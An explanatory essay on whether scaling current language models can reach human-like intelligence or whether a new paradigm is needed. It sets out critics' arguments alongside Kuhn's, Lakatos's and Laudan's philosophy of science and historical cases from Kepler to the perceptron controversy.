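# Does human-like AI need a new paradigm? Kuhn, scaling and the limits of current architectures

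## How today's AI models are built, and the claim that they are not enough

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from an enormous amount of text to predict how a text will continue. The best-known families are OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. People use them as chatbots and increasingly as agents that write software or work on a research problem for hours with little supervision. Much of their progress since about 2020 has come from scaling, which means giving the same basic design more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), data or computation.

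Many researchers think scaling alone will not produce human-like intelligence. Most respondents to a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence thought so, and a few famous researchers have left large companies to build something else. Some compare the missing step to one in the history of physics. Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity. "Today's AI is just like Kepler," the mathematician Kim Jae-kyoung told a forum in Seoul in November 2026, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Scientists weigh what AI really knows at Daesung science forum*. Kim meant that AI finds functions that predict well but does not explain why they hold. On this view, going from Kepler to Newton takes a paradigm shift, the historian Thomas Kuhn's term for when a science replaces its shared theories,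 methods and standards with others that are partly incompatible with them.

### From text to agent

Today's AI models are trained on text, which software cuts into tokens. A token is a common word or a fragment of a rarer one, so "unhappiness" might become "un", "happi" and "ness". Yann LeCun, the Turing Award winner who led AI research at Meta until late 2025, estimates that a typical large model is trained on about 20 trillion tokens. In an interview clip described in IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*, he adds that 20 to 30 trillion tokens is nearly all the text publicly available on the internet, or around 100 terabytes. Images can also be used once software has turned them into tokens.

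The tokens pass through a transformer, a network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. It represents each token as a vector, a list of some thousands of numbers, and updates those vectors layer by layer. The central operation in each layer is attention, which lets one position in the text draw information from earlier positions. From every vector the layer computes three new ones: a query, a key and a value. To update position *i*, it takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of each position *j* up to and including *i*. That gives one score per position. It then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and adds up the values in those proportions:

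output at *i* = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ, where aᵢⱼ is proportional to exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d)

Here d is the length of the query vector, and dividing by the square root of d keeps the scores in a workable range. In "Marie Curie won the prize again, and she", a layer updating the vector for "she" can put a large weight on "Marie" and so add information about who "she" is. After attention, a small network transforms each vector separately, and the next layer begins. At the end, the model converts the last vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. What a query matches depends on the model's parameters, not on rules someone wrote by hand, and a large model has hundreds of billions of parameters.

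In pretraining, those parameters start out random. The training program feeds in real text, and at each position the model assigns probabilities to the next token. The error is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so it is 0.69 if p was 50% and 4.6 if p was 1%. The program then calculates which direction of change in each parameter would reduce the error, and adjusts each one slightly in that direction. It repeats this over trillions of tokens, without human labelling. Other skills can improve prediction; for example, a model that can multiply will do better at predicting what follows "17 × 24 =" than one that cannot. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the online magazine Transformer, concedes to sceptics that these models are, mechanically, "just predicting the next token", but adds that doing it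 this well has forced them to build complex representations of language. Much of the dispute is about how much those representations capture about the world.

A freshly pretrained model only continues text. If asked a question, it may reply with five more, as if continuing an exam paper. So companies train it on sample conversations, then ask people to compare pairs of answers, and train a second model to predict which answer people will prefer. The first model then tries out answers, with the second model's predictions as rewards, and reinforcement learning changes the first model's parameters to make well-rewarded answers more likely. Other AI models now supply a growing share of the feedback.

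The next stage uses tasks that a machine can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers or programs that must pass a set of tests. The model makes many attempts, a checker marks them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The model is therefore no longer only imitating its training text, and it can learn a method that appears nowhere in that text if the method produces answers that pass the check. The obvious weakness is that most real-world tasks can't be checked this way. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of the scaling view, raised this objection early. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (2025), he expected such training to help with mathematics and code but to work poorly in the open-ended real world.

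Models trained this way write long chains of reasoning before they answer, in which they try an approach, check it and start again. Each token they write becomes part of the input for the next, so the text works as scratch paper. Computation used this way is called test-time compute, and it gave companies a second thing to scale.

Finally, a program called a harness turns the model into an agent. Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026) compares the model to an expert locked in a room who can only pass slips of paper under the door. The harness reads each slip, runs the command or fetches the file, and passes back the result. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the harness of its coding assistant Claude Code, more than 500,000 lines of code. Researchers in Abu Dhabi and London estimated that 98.4% of that code was infrastructure around one simple loop, in which the model requests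 an action, the harness carries it out, and the cycle repeats.

The harness can greatly change a model's results. The ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-3 test consists of small, unfamiliar games with no instructions. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with a harness that carried forward only the notes the model chose to keep, and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between turns and compressed long histories.

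The model's parameters (also called weights) stay fixed during use. If an agent discovers a useful trick on Monday, it still has it on Tuesday only if the trick was saved in a note. The company may train a new version later, but the deployed model does not learn from its work the way an employee does.

The "current approach" is to pretrain a transformer to predict human-made data, train it further with feedback and reinforcement learning, and then use it with its weights fixed.

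### Four premises

The new-paradigm claim holds that no amount of scaling of this approach will reach human-like general intelligence, and that a new basic idea is needed. Written out, it has four parts:

1. General or human-like intelligence requires some ability C.
2. Current models lack C.
3. Scaling the current approach will not supply C.
4. What would supply C is a new paradigm, not an extension of the present one.

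In LeCun's version of the argument, C is understanding the physical world well enough to predict what one's own actions will do. To support premise 2, he told a Paris audience in July 2026 that there are no domestic robots, no cars that can drive themselves anywhere, and no machines that match a house cat (The Next Web, *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, 2026).

A calculation and an argument support premise 3. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimates that the optic nerve delivers some 2 megabytes a second. The eyes alone have therefore supplied about 115 terabytes, as much raw data as all that internet text. The argument is that a language model can score every possible next token because the vocabulary is finite, but nobody can list every possible next frame of a video. A system that tries to predict each pixel produces a blurry average.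 For premise 4, LeCun proposes a design called JEPA, which predicts an abstract summary of a scene and ignores unpredictable detail.

LeCun's "never" applies to training on text alone, but for some time models have also trained on images and on the results of their own attempts at tasks. So LeCun could be right about text while premise 3 is false. He would reply that splitting images into tokens and mixing them with text still misses most of what matters about the physical world. That may be true, but it is a separate argument, and the byte count does not support it.

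LeCun also sounds less absolute at some times than at others. At a conference in June 2026, he said there was "a requirement for new paradigms", but allowed that better language models could be one path, if "kind of a slow way" (Observer, *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race*, 2026). By October, his complaint was that language models do not *reliably* understand physical laws or predict the consequences of actions (Nam, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*, 2026). Scaling has often reduced that sort of unreliability.

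The premises also need different kinds of support. Premise 2 can go out of date in a month. Premise 3 is about models that nobody has built, so a list of today's failures cannot prove it without a reason to think that more of the same would not fix them. A person can also accept the first three premises and reject the fourth, because they expect a better memory or a few million hours of robot data to be enough.

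### The critics disagree about what is missing

For Marcus, C is something like dependable comprehension, and the remedy is to combine neural networks with symbolic AI, meaning explicit rules and logic. In early 2025 he wrote that pure scaling had failed and that reliable AI would probably need genuinely new ideas. His position has since shifted. In a November 2026 interview that Infobae discusses, he says that companies have been wrapping their models in conventional programming since late 2023 and won't admit it. On this account, the new ingredient is already in use, in the form of the harness. The ARC-AGI-3 scores give this view some support. But in the rule-based systems of the 1980s the rules contained the expertise, whereas a modern harness mostly manages permissions, tools and memory, and the model supplies the knowledge, so the number of lines of code is poor evidence of which part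 does the thinking.

François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, thinks C is the ability to learn new skills efficiently. In October, Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, repeated his earlier remark that OpenAI had set back progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) by five to ten years. The ARC Prize report on GPT-6 Astra, which Chollet reviewed before publication, is more informative. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines, but with the more generous harness, the model needed fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels. This counts directly against premise 2, at least for small games with fixed rules. ARC Prize does not call the model AGI, since the games are far simpler than the open-ended world.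 The measure also counts only moves made in the game, not the trillions of tokens used to train the model.

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, called language models a dead end in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, arguing that they imitate people and do not learn continually from the consequences of their own actions. He can be mistaken for a supporter of scaling because his essay "The Bitter Lesson" argued that general methods plus computation beat hand-built human knowledge. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks the models generalise much worse than people do. He dates the "age of scaling" to 2020–2025 and says "it's back to the age of research again, just with big computers". He is calling for new ideas, which may or may not amount to a new paradigm.

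On the other side, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, restated in February 2026 his hypothesis from 2017 that clever new methods matter little compared with computing power, data and length of training. Nando de Freitas, then at DeepMind, made the point more emphatically in 2022: "The Game is Over!" Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind is somewhere between the two camps. He defines AGI very demandingly but expects it fairly soon.

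The critics reach the same conclusion for different reasons, so evidence against one argument may not count against another. If a model learns new games as fast as people do, that weakens Chollet's version of premise 2 but not LeCun's.

Premise 1 also depends on the definition of general intelligence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues from the research organisation RAND, defines AGI as systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level. A model could conceivably do that without understanding the physical world as well as a cat does. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues conclude that definitions explain only some of the disagreement about AGI, since people with similar training who look at the same data still reach very different views.

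People also disagree about what counts as "scaling". No result could prove a defender wrong if they count every later addition as scaling, or a critic wrong if they count every addition as a new idea. The definition of the current approach given above includes reinforcement learning, so success from more reinforcement learning counts in favor of scaling. A model that kept updating its own weights as it worked would be a change to the approach.

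### Two questions that people run together

The comparison with Kepler and Newton can be read in two ways. In the first, AI researchers are in Kepler's position, with methods that work but no Newton yet to supply a theory of intelligence. The question is whether the field must change its basic concepts to build human-like AI. In the second reading, which is Kim's, the AI model is in Kepler's position, and the question is whether an AI built in the present way can change the basic concepts of a science.

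IT之家 conflates two arguments when it presents LeCun's case against text-only training as an echo of a paper by Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind, which argues that language models lack the creative leap of human genius. LeCun is discussing what it takes to build a mind at the level of an ordinary person, or even a cat, while Zahavy is discussing Einstein.

Most people never overturn a science but still count as generally intelligent, so a scaled-up model might match them without ever producing a new theory. A model might also find new concepts in physics and remain very bad at clearing a table, in which case LeCun would still be right that household robots need a different design.

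Hassabis deliberately combines the questions. At Davos in January 2026, he said that AGI must show all human cognitive abilities, including the ability to come up with a new theory of physics, as Einstein did with general relativity (transcribed in Marcus, 2026, *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*). Accepting that definition makes conceptual invention one of the candidates for C. Almost every individual human would fail to meet Hassabis's standard.

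The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, bears mainly on the second question. In March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao said that people value the problem partly because solving it would probably require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that on November 20 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof found with Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of computer-checked code, which mathematicians were only starting to read for insight. Two days later Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but stressed how much Alpöge had guided the work, and had heard of no new techniques or concepts in it. That assessment came very early for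 such a long proof, and if new concepts do turn up, the question of how much credit belongs to Alpöge will remain.

AI research is itself a science, so if models built in the present way can produce new basic scientific concepts, they might produce the ones that AI research is missing. The claim that human-like AI needs a new paradigm would then be true as stated, since scaling alone would not have been enough, but the companies that bet on scaling would still have got what they wanted.

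## What Kuhn meant by a paradigm, with Kepler, Newton and Einstein as examples

Thomas Kuhn (1922–1996) took a doctorate in physics and then became a historian of science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* traces the change to a course he taught at Harvard, for which he read Aristotle's physics. It bewildered him at first, then more or less suddenly made sense, because he had stopped judging it by what later scientists knew. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn built a general account of science around such gaps between how scientists in different periods think.

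### Normal science, crisis and revolution

On Kuhn's account, most research is normal science. A community takes some past achievement, such as Newton's *Principia*, as its foundation and works on the puzzles it leaves open. Like someone doing a crossword, the researcher assumes that a solution exists and that finding it depends on skill, so failure reflects badly on the researcher rather than the theory.

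Kuhn saw advantages in sharing a paradigm. He observes that before Newton, writers on optics each had to rebuild the field from its foundations and spent much of their effort arguing with rival schools. Once people agree on the basics, they can do detailed, expensive work that would otherwise make no sense. Kuhn writes that changing the basics, or "retooling", "is an extravagance to be reserved for the occasion that demands it".

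An anomaly is a result that violates the expectations a paradigm creates and is hard to explain within it. The philosopher Karl Popper held that a single reproducible anomaly should be enough to refute a theory. Kuhn thought this would put an end to science, since every theory always faces some anomalies. Researchers solve most of them eventually and leave others for later. An anomaly becomes serious if it calls a basic principle into question, blocks some practical use (calendar design, in Copernicus's day) or remains unsolved for long enough despite the best researchers' efforts. Versions of the theory then multiply and researchers stop agreeing on what the theory is, which Kuhn calls a crisis. During one such crisis, a few months before Werner Heisenberg's breakthrough in quantum mechanics, Wolfgang Pauli wrote to a friend that he wished he had been a movie comedian and had never heard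 of physics.

Kuhn writes that a crisis can end in three ways. Ordinary methods may solve the problem after all, the field may shelve it for a later generation with better tools, or a new paradigm may appear, followed by a fight over whether to accept it. Scientists abandon a troubled paradigm only when they have another to replace it, so rejecting one and accepting the other are a single decision.

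In a 1969 postscript, Kuhn said that a revolution might be small, affecting a community of fewer than twenty-five people and looking like routine progress to everyone else. He also conceded that a crisis usually comes first but doesn't have to. The fourth premise of the new-paradigm claim is therefore easier to satisfy than it sounds, because a change that only specialists in training methods notice could qualify. People who compare the missing step to Newton's or Einstein's work are claiming a much larger change.

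Kuhn's most disputed idea is that successive paradigms are incommensurable, meaning that they have no common measure. The term comes from geometry. No unit of length fits a whole number of times into both the side and the diagonal of a square, although anyone can see which is longer. Similarly, Kuhn thought people could compare rival paradigms but had no neutral procedure for choosing between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three reasons he gave: the standards for a good solution change, training affects what scientists observe, and key words change meaning. Scientists broadly agree that a theory should be accurate, consistent, wide in scope, simple and fruitful, but they have no formula for what to do when one theory is simpler and the other more accurate.

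New paradigms can also lose explanations that the old ones had. Eighteenth-century chemists thought that metals contained a substance called phlogiston, and used it to explain why metals resemble one another much more than their ores do. Antoine Lavoisier's chemistry dropped phlogiston without replacing that explanation, and chemists stopped expecting a theory to provide one. Philosophers call such a loss Kuhn-loss. Kuhn thought it mainly affected qualitative explanations, because scientists would not accept a successor that gave up much of the old theory's quantitative success.

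### One word in twenty-one senses

Margaret Masterman worked on computing and language in Cambridge. Her *The Nature of a Paradigm*, a chapter in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970), lists 21 senses in which Kuhn's book used "paradigm", including a textbook, a myth, an analogy, a machine-tool factory and an anomalous pack of cards. She sorted them into three groups. Metaphysical paradigms are whole ways of seeing the world, sociological paradigms are a community's shared habits and recognised achievements, and constructs are concrete things such as an instrument or a worked solution.

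Masterman sided with Kuhn. She thought his critics had attacked only the metaphysical sense of "paradigm", and that his original idea was the sociological one, in which a set of habits for solving problems can work before anyone has a theory. This fits current AI research rather well, since researchers share a training recipe, a collection of tests and a sense of what a good result looks like, but have no agreed theory of intelligence. The field can therefore have a paradigm while still lacking a theory comparable to Newton's.

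In his postscript, Kuhn put the number of ways he had used "paradigm" at 22, blamed most of the variation on his own inconsistent style, and kept two meanings. The broad one, which he renamed the disciplinary matrix, is everything the members of a specialty share. It includes formulas such as f = ma (force equals mass times acceleration), preferred models such as treating gas molecules as tiny billiard balls, and values such as accuracy.

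The narrow meaning, which Kuhn considered the deeper one, is the exemplar, a solved problem that serves as a model for solving others. Students often report that they understood a chapter perfectly but then could not do the exercises. They lack the ability to see a new situation as like an old one. For a falling stone, f = ma becomes mg = m(d²s/dt²). For a pendulum of length l, it becomes mg sin θ = −ml(d²θ/dt²), and for a gyroscope the resemblance to f = ma is hard to see. In Kuhn's view, people learn what "force" means by working through such cases, and would learn very little from the formula alone.

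### Kepler to Newton

Kuhn cites Kepler's long struggle with the orbit of Mars as a classic case of research driven by an anomaly. Kepler's best scheme with a circular orbit disagreed with Tycho Brahe's observations by up to eight arcminutes, about a quarter of the Moon's apparent width. Earlier astronomers could have blamed poor measurement, but Brahe's measurements were too accurate for that explanation. Kepler eventually gave up circles, and between 1609 and 1619 he published three laws of planetary motion. Planets move in ellipses with the Sun at one focus. The line from the Sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. The square of a planet's period is proportional to the cube of its average distance from the Sun.

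In 1687 Newton showed that all three follow from his laws of motion and an attraction that weakens with the square of distance. The third law is easy to derive for a circular orbit. A planet moving at speed v at distance r needs an acceleration of v²/r towards the Sun to stay on its circle, and gravity supplies GM/r², where M is the Sun's mass and G is a constant. Setting the two equal, and writing v as 2πr/T for a period T, gives:

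T² = 4π²r³ / GM

Kepler had found the proportion, and Newton's version also explains its constant. Newton's version works for the moons of Jupiter too, once Jupiter's mass replaces the Sun's.

Newton's theory also corrects Kepler slightly. The planet pulls on the Sun too, so M should be M + m, where m is the planet's mass. Jupiter has about a thousandth of the Sun's mass, so it finishes its twelve-year orbit about two days sooner than a very light body would at the same distance. The planets also pull on one another, so none of them follows an exact ellipse. The physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem pointed out in 1906 that Newton's theory therefore contradicts the laws from which Newton was supposed to have derived it.

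Even so, this looks more like completing Kepler's astronomy than overthrowing it. The corrections are tiny, and astronomers did not have to give up his ellipses. Kuhn lists Keplerian orbits among the problems every physicist trains on.

Newton's revolution changed what counted as an explanation, and the paradigm it overthrew was Descartes's, not Kepler's. Seventeenth-century natural philosophers had recently agreed that matter acts on matter only by contact. Attraction across empty space looked to them like a return to the "occult qualities" of medieval philosophy, which Molière had mocked through a doctor who explains that opium causes sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. Some rejected Newton's theory on this ground, and Newton himself worked hard to find a mechanism. No one found one, but the *Principia* had become indispensable, and by the middle of the eighteenth century almost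 everyone had accepted attraction as a property of matter.

Kepler wanted to explain why the planets move as they do, which complicates Kim Jae-kyoung's comparison of him with an AI that predicts without explaining. He thought the rotating Sun swept the planets around by something like magnetism, and he presented his work on Mars as a physics of the heavens based on causes. He lacked the concept of inertia, so he believed a planet would stop if nothing kept pushing it. For the analogy to hold, the AI would have to look for causes using the wrong concepts, which is a different defect from not looking for them.

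### Newton to Einstein

Physics textbooks usually present Newton's mechanics as a special case of Einstein's. The difference between them depends on (v/c)², the square of an object's speed as a fraction of the speed of light. For a car on a motorway that is about one part in a hundred trillion, and for the Earth in its orbit one part in a hundred million. Treating this quantity as negligible turns Einstein's equations into Newton's.

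Kuhn replied that Einstein's equations only turn into equations that look like Newton's. Newtonian mass is conserved, while Einsteinian mass can be converted to and from energy. Scientists can measure both in the same way at low speeds, but they are still different concepts. The derivation explains why a driver can safely act as if the universe were Newtonian. A similar argument justifies teaching surveyors Earth-centred astronomy, but it doesn't show that the Earth is at the centre.

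This is a strong point about concepts, but it depends on a contestable theory of meaning, in which changing one term changes all the terms connected with it. Someone who rejects that theory can say that Newton had a good approximate grasp of a quantity that physicists now describe better. Whatever "mass" means, both theories predict Mercury's position on a given night, and astronomers can check those predictions by observation.

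The concept of time changed more plainly than that of mass. In 1904 the Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz was working with equations that relate measurements made at rest to measurements made while moving at speed v. For time, the equation is:

t′ = (t − vx/c²) / √(1 − v²/c²)

Because of the term vx/c², two events that happen at the same time t but in different places x get different values of t′. Lorentz regarded t′ as a mathematical convenience. He thought real time was the time shown by clocks at rest in the ether, the medium that physicists believed carried light. He also thought that moving objects physically contracted in a way that hid their motion through the ether. In 1905 Einstein dropped the ether and treated t′ as the time that a moving clock shows. Whether two distant events are simultaneous then depends on the observer's motion.

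Once Henri Poincaré had refined Lorentz's equations, experiments could not distinguish Lorentz's theory from Einstein's, and for some years physicists spoke of a single "Lorentz–Einstein theory". Einstein's 1905 paper starts with a magnet and a coil of wire rather than a failed prediction. Moving either one towards the other produces the same current, but the accepted theory explained it in two quite different ways, depending on which one moved. According to Kuhn, Einstein saw evidence against the framework in problems that Lorentz and others had seen as puzzles.

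Einstein's version was simpler because it didn't need an undetectable ether. Its greatest advantage was that it led to general relativity, his theory of gravity, but that came a decade later, so nobody could have considered it in 1905. Physicists at the time had to bet on which idea would be more fruitful. If AI researchers face a similar choice between patching a working method and rebuilding it, test scores may not settle it either.

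### Neptune, Vulcan and the Moon

In the 1840s Uranus was straying from its calculated path. Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England each assumed Newton was right and worked out where an unseen planet would have to be to cause the deviation. On his first night of searching, in September 1846, Johann Galle in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of the position Le Verrier had given him.

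In 1859 Le Verrier reported a similar problem with Mercury. The point where its orbit comes closest to the Sun moves slowly around the Sun, mainly because the other planets pull on it, but it moves slightly faster than their pull can explain. Later measurements put the excess at 43 arcseconds per century, at which rate the orbit would take some three million years to turn once. Le Verrier proposed another unseen planet, or a group of small bodies, inside Mercury's orbit. A country doctor reported having seen it cross the Sun, it acquired the name Vulcan, and observers at the eclipse of 1878 said they had seen it again. It does not exist. In November 1915 Einstein calculated from general relativity that the orbit should turn by an extra

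6πGM / c²a(1 − e²)

radians per revolution, where a is half the long axis of the ellipse and e measures how elongated it is. For Mercury this comes to 43 arcseconds per century, with no adjustable number in the formula.

Le Verrier used the same reasoning and the same Newtonian theory to predict Neptune, correctly, and to propose Vulcan, a planet that does not exist. He could not have known from the observations of 1859 that the second case required new physics.

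Kuhn slightly overstates the case when he says that no one seriously questioned Newton's theory because of Mercury. In 1894 the astronomer Asaph Hall noted that the excess would disappear if gravity weakened with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2, and for a time Simon Newcomb, a leading authority on planetary orbits, used the idea. The adjustment explained nothing else, and the Moon's motion later counted against it.

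An earlier discrepancy, in the Moon's orbit, had shown the risk of giving up a theory too soon. For sixty years after Newton's first calculation, theory gave only half the observed motion of the Moon's perigee, the point where its orbit comes closest to the Earth. That error looks far worse than Mercury's 43 arcseconds, and some people, including the French mathematician Alexis Clairaut, proposed changing the law of gravity. Around 1750 Clairaut found that the law didn't need changing and that everyone, including himself, had stopped the calculation too early.

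So a discrepancy may come from an undiscovered object, an imprecise calculation or a wrong theory, and its size doesn't show which. Likewise, when a language model fails at some kind of reasoning, it may lack data, the engineering may be unfinished, or the design may be wrong. A critic who blames the design has to give a reason to rule out the other two explanations.

### Lakatos and Laudan on when to give up

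If scientists can set any anomaly aside for later, it is hard to say when loyalty to a theory becomes unreasonable. Imre Lakatos, a Hungarian philosopher who worked in London, tried to answer this with what PhilPapers' *Imre Lakatos* describes as something of a synthesis of Popper and Kuhn. He said that scientists work in research programmes, each with a hard core of ideas that its members refuse to give up and a protective belt of lesser assumptions that they adjust when predictions fail. Godfrey-Smith (2020) summarises his advice as two rules. Scientists should change only the belt, and the changes should be progressive, meaning that the programme comes to apply to more things or to apply more precisely. A programme is degenerating if its changes only accommodate failed predictions.

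Adding Neptune was progressive, because it predicted something new that turned out to be there. Adding Vulcan also predicted something new, but nobody could confirm it. Hall's exponent changed the core to fit one number. Lakatos's test works best in hindsight, because he accepted that a degenerating programme can recover and didn't say when its members should leave.

Lakatos's criterion is still useful for the dispute over what counts as scaling. When companies add reinforcement learning or longer reasoning to their models, it matters less whether these additions count as scaling than whether they bring successes that people had not already seen and designed for. If each addition fixes only the failure that prompted it, Lakatos would call the programme degenerating, however many failures the additions fix.

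The American philosopher Larry Laudan thought that both Kuhn and Lakatos had made the core too rigid. In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), he described research traditions whose deepest assumptions can change gradually. He judged a tradition by the problems it solves, weighted by importance, minus the anomalies and conceptual difficulties it creates. He also distinguished accepting a tradition from pursuing it. A scientist can accept the tradition that has solved the most so far and reasonably work on a younger one that is improving faster. So a researcher can think transformers are the best AI systems available and still join a company that is building something else. That move reflects the researcher's hopes for the alternative and is weak evidence that transformers have reached a limit.

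### Propellers and jets

AI is at least as much engineering as science, and Kuhn was wary of extending his theory to other fields. He was puzzled by readers who did so, because he had borrowed the pattern of calm periods and sharp breaks from historians of art, literature and politics. He thought his own contribution was mainly to apply it to science, which people had believed developed differently.

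The economist Giovanni Dosi applied Kuhn's idea to technology in *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories* (1982). He described a technological paradigm as a model for solving selected problems using selected scientific principles and materials, similar in role to a scientific paradigm. He called normal progress within a technological paradigm a trajectory. In these terms, pretraining a transformer is the paradigm and making it larger is the trajectory.

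The parallel is imperfect. Technologies can coexist in a way that incompatible theories of gravity cannot, and propeller aircraft, for example, still fly. Buyers can also judge technologies by common measures, as when an airline compares aircraft on speed, range and fuel use without taking a position on aerodynamics. Incommensurability is therefore weaker in engineering, though engineers may still disagree about which problems are worth solving.

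An anomaly can also be a failure that theory predicts before it happens. The historian Edward Constant describes one in *The Origins of the Turbojet Revolution* (1980). Frank Whittle in Britain and a few engineers in Germany began work on jets because aerodynamic theory indicated that propellers would run into trouble, even though propeller aircraft were getting faster every year. In April 1939, years after that work began, a propeller aircraft set a speed record of 755 kilometres an hour. The first jet aircraft flew four months later.

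A propeller's tip moves forward with the aircraft as it spins, so it travels through the air faster than the aircraft does. Rotation alone moves the tip of a three-metre propeller turning 25 times a second at about 236 metres a second. On an aircraft flying at 200 metres a second, the combined speed is √(236² + 200²), or about 309 metres a second. The speed of sound at an altitude of ten kilometres is roughly 300 metres a second, and close to that speed shock waves form and the propeller loses efficiency. The theory also indicated that streamlined aircraft could fly much faster than this if something other than a propeller drove them.

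Constant called this a presumptive anomaly. The existing technology works, but scientific theory implies either that it will fail under future conditions or that a radically different technology would do much better.

Most critics of scaling make this kind of claim. They know that today's models earn money and keep improving, but their third premise is about what will happen when companies push the current approach further. Yann LeCun's argument that nobody can list every possible next frame of a video gives a reason in principle why a method that works for text should fail elsewhere. Richard Sutton's argument that a learner must experience the consequences of its own actions also gives a reason in principle. Good results from current models do not refute these arguments, just as the 1939 speed record did not refute Whittle.

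Whittle had a well-tested theory for predicting roughly when a technology would start to fall short, and the critics mostly lack one. Engineers could calculate the speed at which a given propeller would lose efficiency and check it in a wind tunnel. No comparable theory of learning lets researchers calculate the size at which a transformer will stop improving at, say, planning.

Presumptive anomalies can also be false alarms. Chipmakers use light to print circuits on silicon, and for years experts predicted that the wavelength of light would soon force them to switch to X-rays or electron beams. Rebecca Henderson found in 1995 that the predicted limit kept receding. The experts had the physics right, but they had assumed that lenses and light-sensitive coatings would not improve, and engineers went on improving both.

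## Whether artificial intelligence has had paradigm shifts

AI researchers use the term "paradigm shift" more loosely than Kuhn did. *Paradigm Shift in Natural Language Processing* (2021) counts a shift whenever researchers begin to solve a task, such as picking out events in a text, with a different kind of method, and finds that such shifts have become more frequent. For Kuhn, a shift also involves an anomaly, usually a crisis, new standards for a good solution, and often the loss of something the old approach could explain. The difference matters because people who expect a new paradigm in AI often point out that the field has changed course before. If it has had several paradigm shifts in seventy years, another would be no great surprise.

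### Dhar's four paradigms

Vasant Dhar, a professor at New York University, uses Kuhn's terms to tell the history of AI in *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He counts four paradigms and describes the bottleneck that led from each to the next.

Expert systems, which dominated from the mid-1960s to the late 1980s, applied rules that engineers had obtained from human experts. Collecting the rules could take years, and rules that made sense individually gave odd results when many were combined. Machine learning systems learned their rules from data instead, but someone still had to convert the raw data into features, for instance by looking at a scan and recording "large spots on the liver". Deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, takes the scan itself as input. But each model did only one job, so a network that predicts pneumonia from one hospital's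 records may do badly at another hospital. Pretrained models such as GPT removed that limit, and Dhar calls their paradigm "general intelligence".

These are engineering bottlenecks more than crises, and Dhar says he uses "paradigm" in a generic sense, for the theories and methods a community accepts. His last step, from deep learning to "general intelligence", is harder to defend. He takes from Kuhn the idea that each paradigm has its exemplar, but gives both of these the same one, the deep neural network. By that test, the move to models like GPT extended an existing paradigm. His list also starts too late to include the first neural networks, which were defeated in the 1960s in one of the field's most famous disputes.

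### The perceptron controversy

In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, designed the Mark I Perceptron, a machine that learned to recognise simple images. It had a 400-pixel camera, 512 adjustable weights and eight outputs, the historian Thomas Haigh writes in *Between the Booms*, published in Communications of the ACM. According to Transformer, The New York Times predicted a successor that would walk, talk and be conscious of its own existence. Rosenblatt's rivals worked on symbolic AI, which used explicit rules.

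An artificial neuron of Rosenblatt's kind multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and fires if the total exceeds a threshold θ. With two inputs that are each 0 or 1, it fires when

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > θ

An artificial neuron with two inputs fires when the weights of the inputs that are on add up to more than a threshold. With weights of 1 and a threshold of 1.5, it fires only when both inputs are on. But no choice of weights and threshold makes it fire only when exactly one input is on, a function called exclusive-or. It would have to fire for either input alone, so the weights w₁ and w₂ must each be greater than the threshold θ. It must not fire when both inputs are off, so θ can't be negative. But then w₁ + w₂ is also greater than θ, so the neuron fires when both inputs are on.

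One extra neuron between the inputs and the output solves the problem. It fires only when both inputs are on, and then sends the output neuron a strong negative signal. But no one had a rule for training several layers that was comparable to Rosenblatt's rule for a single layer, which was certain to find suitable weights if they existed.

*Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991), a doctoral thesis that draws on interviews with people involved, showed that much of the usual story about the decline of neural network research is wrong. In that story, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT ended the research for a generation by proving the limits of perceptrons in their book *Perceptrons* (1969). But Rosenblatt had published a list of fifteen problems with perceptrons in 1962, and a 1961 review article had already used exclusive-or as its example. By the mid-1960s,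 Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford was turning to signal processing, and a group at the Stanford Research Institute was turning to symbolic AI and robotics. Minsky and Papert's theorems concerned single-layer networks, and they offered only an "intuitive judgement" that extending the work to deeper networks would be sterile. Rosenblatt's colleague David Block objected that they had treated a provisional step as the finished design.

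Minsky and Papert later described the book differently. In 1981 Minsky told an interviewer that several thousand papers on perceptrons had appeared before 1969 and that the book had put a stop to them. By 1988 interest in neural networks had revived, and Papert said that more than half of the book reported findings favourable to perceptrons.

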